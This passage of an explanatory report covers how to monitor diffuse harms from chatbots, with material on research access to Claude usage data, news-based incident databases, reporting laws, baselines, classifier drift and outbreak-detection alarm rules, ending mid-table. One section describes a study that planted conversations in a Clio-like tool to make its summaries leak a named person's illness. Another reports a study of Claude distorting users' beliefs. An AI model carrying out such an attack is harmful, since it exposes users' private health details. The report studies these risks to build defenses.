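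A pilot in spring 2026 went further by letting outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, and received only totals. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why.

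A sample of 250,000 conversations would be large enough for useful monitoring. If 0.15% of them met some definition of harm, the sample would contain about 375 cases, and comparing two such samples could distinguish a change of roughly 15% from chance.

Working quickly and checking the results were harder. The partnerships began in February, the conversations dated from April and May, and Anthropic published in August, when two of the three groups were still writing up their results. Because the researchers could not read any Claude conversations, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude data, and Anthropic withdrew all the results of one Oxford question because its prompt was probably badly phrased. A question that had already been through this process could be rerun much faster. But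 each study drew its own sample from a single period, so the pilot produced no time series. METR's study came closest, because its sample spanned the release of a new model and allowed a before-and-after comparison.

### News reports against mandatory ones

Anyone can search incident databases, and no AI company decides what goes in them. To find out how well these databases track a harm, Abraham and colleagues chose self-driving car collisions, for which much better records exist. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 news reports.

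The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California's records listed up to 22 collisions a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting the database's counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then used each series separately to assign every month to one of their six phases of harm. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

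kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

They also ran a program that looks for changepoints, meaning dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found five in California's records and three in the database. Only two dates appeared in both, February 2021 and November 2024. The database did not show California's other three shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023.

The most telling case is Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving incidents in the database rose over the following months because the story attracted so much coverage. Anyone relying on the news would have concluded that the danger was growing, even though one of the two companies behind most of the collisions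 had stopped operating.

Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period is only 74 months long. Their percentages were calculated from 85, since 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3% and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. The position of the Cruise changepoint in the series confirms the January 2019 start, so the end date is probably wrong. But 85 months would run to January 2026, and the copy of the database they describe dates from October 2025, so some months they counted as having no incidents may have had no data. This hardly affects the conclusion, because removing 11 empty months would raise the agreement only to 17.6%.

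A bigger reservation is that the test guaranteed disagreement in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and California's records never fell into that phase. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times (33%), compared with about 21% expected by chance. The two sources also differed in coverage, because the database included incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The database is therefore somewhat better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests, but still far too weak to serve as an indicator.

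Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same reports by reading them. They identified three turning points themselves: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Their argument is plausible, but no independent panel tried the method, and they already knew the industry's history, which experts would not have for a harm that is still emerging.

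Reports can also be late. Self-driving reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, although the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half appeared within about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Severity ratings were also unreliable, since none of the 75 incidents had the top rating even though they included deaths.

If a news-based database cannot track car crashes, which have a date, a place and usually a witness, it will do worse with gradual harms, such as people slowly ceasing to confide in their friends. Such databases are more useful for suggesting what to look for, because their reports describe how a harm came about, which totals do not.

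### What the law requires

California's collision reports exist because a law requires them. Several newer laws require AI companies to report or share information, but they vary in scope. The table lists these laws as enacted.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | August 2025 | Nothing required |
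| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | August 2026 | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days | August 2026 | Nothing required |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | October 2025 for non-public data | The researchers' findings |
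| California SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Report each year how often they referred users to crisis services | July 2027 | The state posts the data online |
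| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 | Annual reports by a state office |

The August 2026 dates come from the AI Act as passed in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. The delay would matter little for ordinary chatbots, because "high-risk" mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit and education.

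Mengesha and colleagues criticise the incident rules as narrow and fragmented. In the EU, reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The EU definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither state requires public disclosure, which is true of individual reports.

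The main problem for diffuse harm is that a duty to report incidents starts when somebody recognises an incident, and a diffuse harm may never produce one. Broader definitions would not solve this. Surveillance requires a regular count under a fixed definition, including in weeks when nothing seems wrong.

SB 243 comes closest, as it requires a count of referrals to crisis services every year, whether or not anything has happened. But the count could rise because more users are suicidal, because more people use the chatbot, or because the chatbot has become better at detecting suicidal users. Annual reporting is also too infrequent for early warning. The law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and it is debatable whether that includes general assistants.

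Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the most promising legal route for research. It covers systemic risks that include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and approved researchers must publish their results free of charge. But it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot itself or a service that includes it. Platforms may also ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A legal right to data doesn't guarantee access, either. In October 2025, as Platformer noted, the EU accused Meta and TikTok of failing to give researchers the data they were entitled to.

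### Privacy and commercial objections

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, so there is a serious case against sharing usage records. Removing names is not enough to protect them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio, fed it a mixture of real public chats and invented medical ones, and added conversations designed to make the summaries reveal a chosen person's illness. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they thought they had succeeded. The AI model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

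Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It argues that an attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify any user, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test for an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand.

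The 65% figure assumes that the target's conversation is among those analysed. A small random sample usually would not include it, which supports Anthropic's position on one-off studies. Continuous surveillance, however, would repeat the same published question on a predictable schedule. This would give an attacker the information that Anthropic relies on withholding, and many chances for the target to appear in a sample. Anthropic also argues that nobody could easily identify users by combining several studies, because each draws its own sample from its own period, but says it would revisit that view if it supported longitudinal research.

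A mathematical guarantee would be safer than secrecy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, propose a tool similar to Clio that satisfies differential privacy, a rule limiting how much any one person's data can affect what is published. In its simplest form, the rule says that for any possible result,

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and the usual way to achieve it for a count is to add random noise. Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich written descriptions.

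Surveillance could rely on counts alone, without the descriptions. If a company published one national count a week and limited its total ε to 1 over a year, each week's share would be 1/52, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 74 people. That noise would be negligible in a weekly count of 100,000 but would hide five cases in a single county. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to withhold detailed local data but a weak reason to withhold national totals. Adding noise does not address the objection to a machine reading people's conversations at all, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find the practice invasive.

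People outside an AI company cannot check the totals it reports. The company might choose a flattering definition of what it counts, or its detector might be poor. Statistical agencies have long dealt with a similar problem by letting approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure facilities, where staff inspect the results before releasing them. An AI company could do the same, or it could let outside assessors work inside the company and compare a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations with the published definition. Either arrangement means a few more people read private conversations, so it suits occasional checks on the detector better than the weekly count.

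Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Tamkin and colleagues say that competitors could learn about a company's customers from its usage data, and that this discourages companies from publishing the data even when doing so would be in the public interest. Lawsuits may add to the reluctance. OpenAI mentions in its February update that a California court had grouped together several mental health cases involving ChatGPT, and a company in that position might well hesitate to publish a rising count of users in crisis.

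A company could easily answer part of this objection by publishing an index that starts at 100 and keeping the underlying numbers private, because surveillance depends more on changes than on levels. OpenAI already does this in Signals, which shows regional growth relative to July 2023. An index would do less to ease the fear of lawsuits, since a rise from 100 to 130 looks bad whatever the underlying numbers are. Voluntary publication also puts the company that goes first at a disadvantage, because it alone gets the headlines. Requiring every large provider to report the same count on the same day would remove that disadvantage and show whether a rise was confined to one product.

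## Estimating what would be normal

If an AI company published a daily count of conversations in which users showed serious distress, analysts would need a baseline, or expected count, to tell whether a figure of 27,000 was unusual. The simplest baseline is a recent average. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes a CDC method that averages the previous seven counts. This method suits indicators with little history.

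But a recent average soon includes the change it should detect. When Salmon and colleagues applied the method to weekly salmonella cases in Germany, an outbreak in 2011 pushed the alarm threshold so high that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterwards. The average also doesn't adjust for the season, so an illness that rises every summer could cause false alarms each year.

### Building an expected count

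A regression on several years of data does better, because it separates the ordinary reasons why a count rises and falls. Adapted to a chatbot, a simple version is

μ_t = E_t × exp(α + βt + s_t + d_t + h_t)

where exp(x) means e^x, with e ≈ 2.718. The symbols are:

- μ_t: the expected count on day t.
- E_t: the exposure that day, here in millions of conversations.
- α: the starting level. Exp(α) is the number of cases per million conversations at the start.
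- β: the trend, or growth per day in the rate of cases.
- s_t: the effect of the season.
- d_t: the effect of the day of the week.
- h_t: the effect of holidays and known events, such as a celebrity's suicide. It is zero on ordinary days.

Statisticians call the exposure term an offset. They fix its effect in advance rather than estimating it from the data, so that doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected count. The table shows the calculation for an ordinary Sunday in January, using invented values.

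| Part | Value | Effect on the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure, E_t | 40 | 40 million conversations |
| Level, α | 6.215 | 500 cases per million |
| Trend, βt | 0.0002 × 500 days = 0.10 | +10.5% |
| Season, s_t | 0.05 | +5.1% |
| Day of the week, d_t | 0.10 | +10.5% |
| Holidays and events, h_t | 0 | None |

The expected count is 40 × exp(6.215 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10), or about 25,700, so the observed 27,000 is 5% higher than expected. With 44 million conversations that day, the expected count would have been about 28,200, and 27,000 would have been low.

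Whether an excess of 5% is unusual depends on how much the count normally varies. Salmon and colleagues set the variance to φμ_t, where μ_t is the expected count and φ (phi) is at least 1. If φ is 1, the standard deviation is about 160, so the excess of 1,300 is about eight standard deviations. Real counts usually vary more. With a φ of 25, the standard deviation is about 800 and the excess could easily be chance.

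The trend term can hide a harm that develops slowly. For example, if a chatbot gradually makes its users more distressed, a regression that analysts refit every week will treat the increase as normal growth. Analysts can avoid this by fitting the model to an early period and projecting it forwards, but the projection becomes less reliable every year.

### Why AI's history is a poor guide

Many European health institutes compare the current week with the same time of year in earlier years. Taking the matching week and the three weeks on either side from each of the past five years gives 5 × 7 = 35 weeks for comparison. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its records don't yet go back five years. The best remedy is to use indicators whose records began before chatbots, such as emergency visits or helpline calls.

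For harms that appear only in conversations, a company can at least label its old records with its current classifier, the AI model that decides which conversations count as cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a study of whether Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The researchers applied one classifier to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. They found a sharp rise in cases around June 2025, even within individual topics. Because they used the same classifier throughout, a change of classifier can't explain the rise, though it might reflect a change in who gives feedback.

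Rapid growth in use is a reason to include an offset, but exposure can be hard to measure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave eight popular tools, weighting older stars less. After adjusting for this count and for public interest in deepfakes, they found that incidents shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. That much warning would be valuable, but they found the shift in hindsight, and stars measure a tool's popularity with programmers, not how often people use it.

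An offset also assumes that new users have the same underlying risk as existing ones. If a chatbot becomes popular with teenagers, its rate of distressed conversations may rise without anyone becoming more distressed. To correct for this, analysts can calculate a rate for each age group and combine the rates using fixed weights, a method epidemiologists call standardisation.

The pandemic also disrupted many of the older series just before chatbots arrived. Abraham and colleagues think changes in testing during the pandemic probably explain the shift in California's self-driving collisions in early 2020. A return to normal after 2021 could look like an effect of AI. Analysts can leave out 2020 and 2021, but they then have to project further. If they fit a trend to 2015–2019 and project it to 2026, an error of one percentage point in annual growth becomes an error of about 7% in the expected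 count. The best approach is to fit the model twice, once without those years and once with a separate level for them, and to be suspicious of any alarm that appears in only one version.

Companies also change their models without notice, which can alter people's exposure between measurements. The best remedy would be a public log of every change to a chatbot's model, instructions and safety filters. Running a fixed set of test conversations every day could reveal changes missing from the log. Analysts should mark updates on their charts but not automatically start a new baseline after each one, because that would hide the harm if an update made the chatbot more harmful. Releasing an update to some users first would help show whether it caused a change.

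### Ambient exposure

People who avoid AI are an imperfect baseline for people who use it, because they are still exposed to it indirectly, for example through AI-written posts. Parikh and colleagues point out that one person's AI use can also affect other people, because algorithms choose what to show people partly based on how others behave.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can make the harm look too small, because AI can affect non-users too. Suppose that AI-written posts raise the share of people who believe a false claim about a vaccine from 10% to 12% among users and non-users alike, and that using a chatbot raises it further, to 13%. The comparison would show an effect of one percentage point, although AI's total effect on users is three points.

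The best remedy is to measure ambient exposure and compare people with more of it to people with less. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views go to posts that break a given rule. The estimates can be split by country. Counting views is better than counting posts because some posts reach millions of people and others reach nobody. A similar system could estimate the share of views that go to AI-written posts, if a classifier could recognise those posts reliably.

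### When the classifier changes

Pinterest has already replaced the AI model that labels its posts. Replacing a classifier matters most when the harm is rare, as Dobi and colleagues show with a simple formula:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the classifier's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate, the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is 0.10%, r is 90% and f is 0.10%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. If a new classifier halves f to 0.05%, the measured rate falls to 0.14%. The harm would appear to have dropped by a quarter, although only the classifier had changed.

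Analysts who know r and f can correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With the first classifier, this gives (0.19% − 0.10%) / (90% − 0.10%), or 0.10%.

Estimating f precisely enough is difficult. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software research, recommends keeping 50 to 100 examples labelled by experts and testing the classifier on them whenever its model or instructions change. That is a sensible check for common categories, but a classifier that wrongly flags one non-case in 1,000 would probably make no such errors on 100 examples. Reliably detecting a fall in f from 0.10% to 0.05% would take roughly 47,000 non-cases for each classifier. It takes less work to run the old and new classifiers on the same large sample and have people read only the conversations that the two classify differently. Dobi and colleagues also keep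 the model version fixed where they can and periodically relabel old data. Relabelling is the best remedy if the old data still exist.

A provider may also change a model without telling the people who use it as a classifier. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples into the stream of new ones. Because these examples stay the same, a shift in the classifier's scores on them means the classifier has changed. In tests on chatbot replies, this method detected an unannounced change of model in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the model stricter scoring instructions, the method correctly attributed the shift in scores to the model in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

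The classifier has to score the fixed examples often enough for a change in the classifier to be detected before it triggers a false alarm about the product. Li was also tracking average quality scores, where shifts are easier to see than in the rate of a rare harm. Fixed examples go out of date. If teenagers adopt new slang for self-harm, a classifier can keep a perfect score on the old examples while missing more and more real cases.

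### Correcting for late reports

Recent counts often look low because some reports haven't arrived yet. Nowcasting means estimating the current situation from incomplete recent data. *Innovations in public health surveillance* (Rilkoff, Struck and colleagues, 2024) reports that nowcasting gave New York City accurate estimates of COVID-19 rates despite delays between testing and reporting. The simplest method divides the number of reports so far by the share that has usually arrived by that time.

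| Week of the incident | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four weeks ago | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Three weeks ago | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Two weeks ago | 77 | 70% | 110 |
| Last week | 48 | 40% | 120 |

Judging by the reports so far, incidents have halved, but the corrected figures show a 20% rise. The latest estimate is also the least certain, because scaling the 48 reports up to an estimate of 120 also scales up the chance variation, from about 7 to about 17.

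Nowcasting works only if the pattern of delays is stable. If a scandal made journalists report cases faster, so that 80% arrived in the first week instead of 40%, a week with 100 incidents would produce 80 reports and an estimate of 200. Nowcasting also cannot correct for incidents that nobody ever reports.

Correcting for reporting delays is harder for the self-driving incidents, which took 170 days on average to be reported. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve in which about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 88% within a year, so analysts would multiply the count of month-old incidents by about 1.7. But with at most four incidents a month, one report more or less would change the result greatly, and a month with no reports would remain at zero.

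### Google Flu Trends

An indicator can also fail because its link to the harm changes. Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's estimates took about a day, while the CDC took one to two weeks to publish this figure. To build the system, Google compared 50 million common searches with CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

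*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's flu estimates with official data over ten flu seasons. In the period Google had used to select the searches, the estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the national figures. Once the system was live, this fell to 64%. For New York, it fell from 89% to 3%.

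In spring 2009, the system almost completely missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, estimating only 3% of the true excess in flu-like illness over the seasonal baseline. A likely reason is that Google had chosen from so many searches that some matched the flu by coincidence. Its engineers had already removed searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as the flu. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in the journal Science, concludes that the system was partly detecting winter, which was no help in detecting a pandemic that began in spring.

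*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google revised the system in September 2009 using data from the start of the pandemic. When Google applied the new version to the past, it reproduced 94% of the spring excess, but Google had already used data from that period to revise it. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the true peak was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that it overestimated the season's excess by a factor of 2.7. Even so, its estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation that season, because they rose and fell roughly in step with the flu. An indicator can therefore correlate closely with a harm and still be badly wrong about its size.

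*The Parable of Google Flu* blames the overestimates more on changes to Google's search engine than on alarming news coverage, which many people blamed. The coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but the system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, which is too long for a panic to explain. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Nobody outside Google could check this properly, because Google never published the 45 searches the system used.

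Chatbots could cause the same problem. If an update made a chatbot ask more often how its users were feeling, more of them would mention distress, and the count would rise even if nobody felt worse.

Later researchers fixed much of the problem. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model that combines search data with past CDC figures, lets the weight of each search term vary separately, and is refitted every week to the latest two years of data. The table shows each system's typical error (root mean square error) relative to that of reusing the previous week's CDC figure, which scores 1.

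| Period | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 2.22 | 0.61 |
| 2009 H1N1 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2012–13 season | 4.45 | 0.69 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Over the whole period, Google Flu Trends was less accurate than using the previous week's official figure as the estimate. Its score for the pandemic overstates its accuracy, because Google had used some of the same data to revise the system. ARGO also underestimated the start of the pandemic, but its estimates improved a week later, when the model gave searches more weight. Search data are still useful. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google Flu Trends to a continually updated model based on past flu figures reduced errors by 16% to 53%. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* extends ARGO to individual states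 and adds electronic health records.

All of these repairs depend on weekly CDC figures that show how far off the last estimate was. No equivalent figures exist for AI harms. A regular survey could serve the same purpose, but a quarterly one would take months to reveal that an indicator had gone wrong.

### Substitutes for a clean baseline

One substitute is a comparison series, which is a count that AI should not affect but that otherwise changes for the same reasons as the count being studied. A school that wanted to know whether chatbots were drawing pupils away from its counsellor could compare counsellor visits with visits to the nurse for injuries. Suppose that counsellor visits fell from 200 to 150 a month, while injury visits fell by 10%, from 100 to 90, perhaps because the school had fewer pupils. The school would then expect 180 counsellor visits, so the unexplained fall would be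 30 instead of 50. This assumes that both counts would have changed by the same percentage without AI, which the school can check only for earlier years.

Regions or age groups with low AI use can also serve as comparison groups, even if some of their members use AI. The comparison assumes that, without AI, their outcomes would have followed the same trend as everyone else's, and that their ambient exposure is lower or at least hasn't changed differently. The differences in outcomes are also likely to be small. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues use, about 20% of college-educated adults used AI daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. If daily use doubled someone's risk of a problem from 5% to 10%, the rates in the two groups would be 6.0% and 5.4%. Education affects health in many other ways, so a gap of 0.6 percentage points would not show that AI was responsible.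 A change in the gap over several years would be more informative.

A frozen reference classifier is an old version that analysts keep running alongside the current one. It gives a continuous series measured the same way throughout, but the series is reliable only if people keep expressing the harm in the same way. The old model must also remain available, so a model with public weights is safer because researchers can keep their own copy.

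Surveys that repeat the same questions can cover non-users and don't depend on an AI company's cooperation. Their results are comparable over time only if people keep understanding the questions in the same way and the mix of respondents stays similar. Questions about outcomes, such as whether someone has confided in another person during the past month, should stay comparable for longer than questions about "AI", a word whose meaning keeps changing. Two surveys of 10,000 people each could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 5.9%. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Such a survey is the most urgent of these substitutes to start, because researchers can relabel old conversations but can't go back and ask people how they felt.

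## Alarm rules for sudden changes

An alarm rule sets a limit above the expected count and raises an alarm when the observed count passes it. The rules in this section mostly test the count for one day or week at a time, so they suit sudden jumps. Slow trends need other methods, such as cumulative sums.

AI could cause sudden jumps in harm. For example, a faulty model update might make a chatbot respond worse to people in crisis, a new feature might draw teenagers into long private conversations, or a false claim about a vaccine might go viral.

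### Control charts

The simplest rule is the control chart, which engineers developed to monitor factories. Analysts calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the counts from a stable period and then keep the limit fixed:

limit = μ + 3σ

If the counts follow a bell curve, 0.135% of ordinary weeks exceed this limit, which is about one false alarm every 14 years. A fixed limit also keeps raising alarms for as long as a harm lasts.

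The rule fails when the normal level changes. Suppose a chatbot's crisis conversations average 100 a week with a standard deviation of 14, so the limit is 142. If use of the chatbot grows by 2% a week, the expected count passes the limit after 18 weeks, and from then on the rule raises an alarm in most weeks.

### The EARS rules

The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) avoids this problem by recalculating the limit every day. It was meant for temporary use around events such as the Olympics, where little earlier data exists, but health departments increasingly used it as a standard system after September 2001, according to Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*. It has three rules:

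- **C1** = (today's count − mean of the previous seven days) / standard deviation of those seven days. It raises an alarm above 3.
- **C2** is the same, but its seven-day baseline ends three days before today, which leaves a gap of two days. It also raises an alarm above 3.
- **C3** adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 today and on each of the two previous days. It raises an alarm above 2.

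If C2 is 1.8 for three days in a row, C3 is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 and raises an alarm, although no single day was very unusual.

The gap in C2 matters when a jump lasts more than one day. Suppose a daily count of about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, jumps to 150 and stays there. C1 raises an alarm on the first day. On the second day, its baseline includes one count of 150, which increases the mean to 107 and the standard deviation to about 21. The limit is now about 171, so C1 raises no alarm even though the count is still 150. C2 raises alarms through the third day.

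Seven days is also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that the count on an ordinary day exceeds C1's limit 1.55% of the time rather than 0.135%. For a daily count, that means nearly six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

Small counts make this worse. If the last seven counts were two 1s and five 2s, the limit is 3.2, and a count of 4 or more occurs by chance 9.5% of the time. New York City reduced this problem by raising the minimum standard deviation in its version of C2 from 0.2 to 1, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. In this example, a minimum of 1 would cut the false alarm rate to about 3%.

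### Exponentially weighted moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines today's count with earlier ones, giving less weight to older counts:

z_t = λy_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

Here y_t is today's count, z_{t−1} is yesterday's average, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The rule raises an alarm when today's average, z_t, is too far above the baseline. The CDC's software uses a λ of 0.4 for gradual events and 0.9 for sudden ones, and its *pynssp.detectors package* describes the 0.9 setting as approximating C2.

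Averaging reduces chance variation. If the daily counts are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of z_t is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.5σ when λ is 0.4 and about 0.9σ when λ is 0.9. The table shows how many of its own standard deviations z_t would typically be above its baseline after a lasting jump and after a spike. With a limit of 3, the slower setting (λ = 0.4) detects the lasting jump on the third day but misses the spike, while the faster setting (λ = 0.9) detects the spike but misses the lasting jump.

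| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting jump of 2σ, first day | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Lasting jump of 2σ, third day | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| One-day spike of 3.5σ | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The slower average also takes time to fall. If a company counted some conversations twice and produced a one-day spike of 10σ, z_t would still be 4.8 standard deviations high the next day, when the count was back to normal.

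### The Farrington method

Unlike EARS, the Farrington method allows for the season, using counts from earlier years and a regression like the one in the previous section. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the expected count, μ₀, from past weeks. The original version used only the weeks around the same date in earlier years. The later "flexible" version uses all weeks from the past five years, divides the year into ten periods with separate levels, and leaves out the latest 26 weeks in case an outbreak has already begun.
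2. Estimate φ, the ratio of the variance to the mean.
3. Reduce the weight of unusually high past weeks and fit the regression again.
4. Calculate the limit, U = μ₀ + z√(φμ₀ + v), where v is the variance of the estimate of μ₀. England uses a false alarm rate of 0.5%, for which z is 2.58.
5. Calculate the exceedance score, (observed count − μ₀) / (U − μ₀), and raise an alarm if it is at least 1.

The limit in step 4 assumes that counts follow a bell curve, but real counts are skewed towards high values. Analysts correct for this by transforming the counts or using a negative binomial distribution, which allows for skew and extra variation.

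Step 2 is necessary because a simple Poisson model assumes that events are independent, so the variance equals the mean. Crisis contacts are not independent, because the same person may contact a helpline repeatedly and alarming news can affect many people at once. If each distressed person makes three contacts in the same week, the variance is three times the mean, so φ is 3. A limit three standard deviations above the mean under the Poisson model is then only 1.7 standard deviations above it, and about 4% of ordinary weeks exceed the limit.

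Step 3 keeps an old outbreak from raising the limit and hiding a new one. It measures roughly how many standard deviations, s, each past week was above its expected count. If s is above a cut-off, the week's weight becomes proportional to 1/s², so a week four standard deviations too high counts a sixteenth as much as an ordinary one.

The original cut-off was 1, which about 16% of ordinary weeks exceed by chance. Giving less weight to so many ordinary weeks made the expected count and φ too low, so the limit was too low as well. The flexible version uses a cut-off of 2.58, which about 0.5% of ordinary weeks exceed.

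The flexible version leaves out the latest 26 weeks, so a lasting jump can keep raising alarms for six months, whereas C1 stops raising them almost at once. But the flexible version must then project its trend half a year forward, which is risky when AI use is growing unevenly.

### Two rules on one series

Suppose a youth helpline counts the contacts each week in which a young person in crisis mentions a chatbot. These are invented counts for 12 weeks, starting in mid-July:

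36, 47, 33, 41, 50, 38, 35, 66, 72, 63, 70, 100

Contacts rise every year in week 8, when school starts. In week 12, a faulty chatbot update causes a real jump. The table shows results for C1, calculated from the previous seven weeks instead of seven days, and for a simplified Farrington method. The Farrington calculation uses 21 counts, from the matching week and the three weeks on either side in each of three earlier years. It assumes no growth in chatbot use and no past outbreaks.

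| | Week 8 | Week 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed count | 66 | 100 |
| C1: mean of the previous seven weeks | 40.0 | 56.3 |
| C1: standard deviation | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| C1: limit | 40.0 + 3 × 6.4 = 59 | 56.3 + 3 × 15.3 = 102 |
| **C1: result** | **Alarm** | **No alarm** |
| Farrington: mean of the 21 earlier counts | 55 | 68 |
| Farrington: standard deviation | 16 | 10 |
| Farrington: φ | 16² / 55 = 4.7 | 10² / 68 = 1.5 |
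| Farrington: limit | 55 + 2.58 × √(256 + 256/21) = 97 | 68 + 2.58 × √(100 + 100/21) = 94 |
| Farrington: exceedance score | 11 / 42 = 0.3 | 32 / 26 = 1.2 |
| **Farrington: result** | **No alarm** | **Alarm** |

C1 raises a false alarm in week 8 because it compares the start of term with the summer holidays. It then misses the jump to 100 in week 12 because its baseline contains three holiday weeks and four school weeks, and the difference between them inflates the standard deviation.

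The Farrington method gets both weeks right, but it has a similar weakness in week 8. The seven-week window covers the end of the holidays and the start of term, so φ is high and the limit is 97. If a faulty update had pushed contacts to 90 that week, the method would not have raised an alarm.

### How the rules perform in tests

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated weekly series with different trends, seasonal patterns and amounts of variation, and with outbreaks of different sizes added. The table shows the average results for five of the methods.

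| Rule | False alarms, as a share of weeks without an outbreak | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week |
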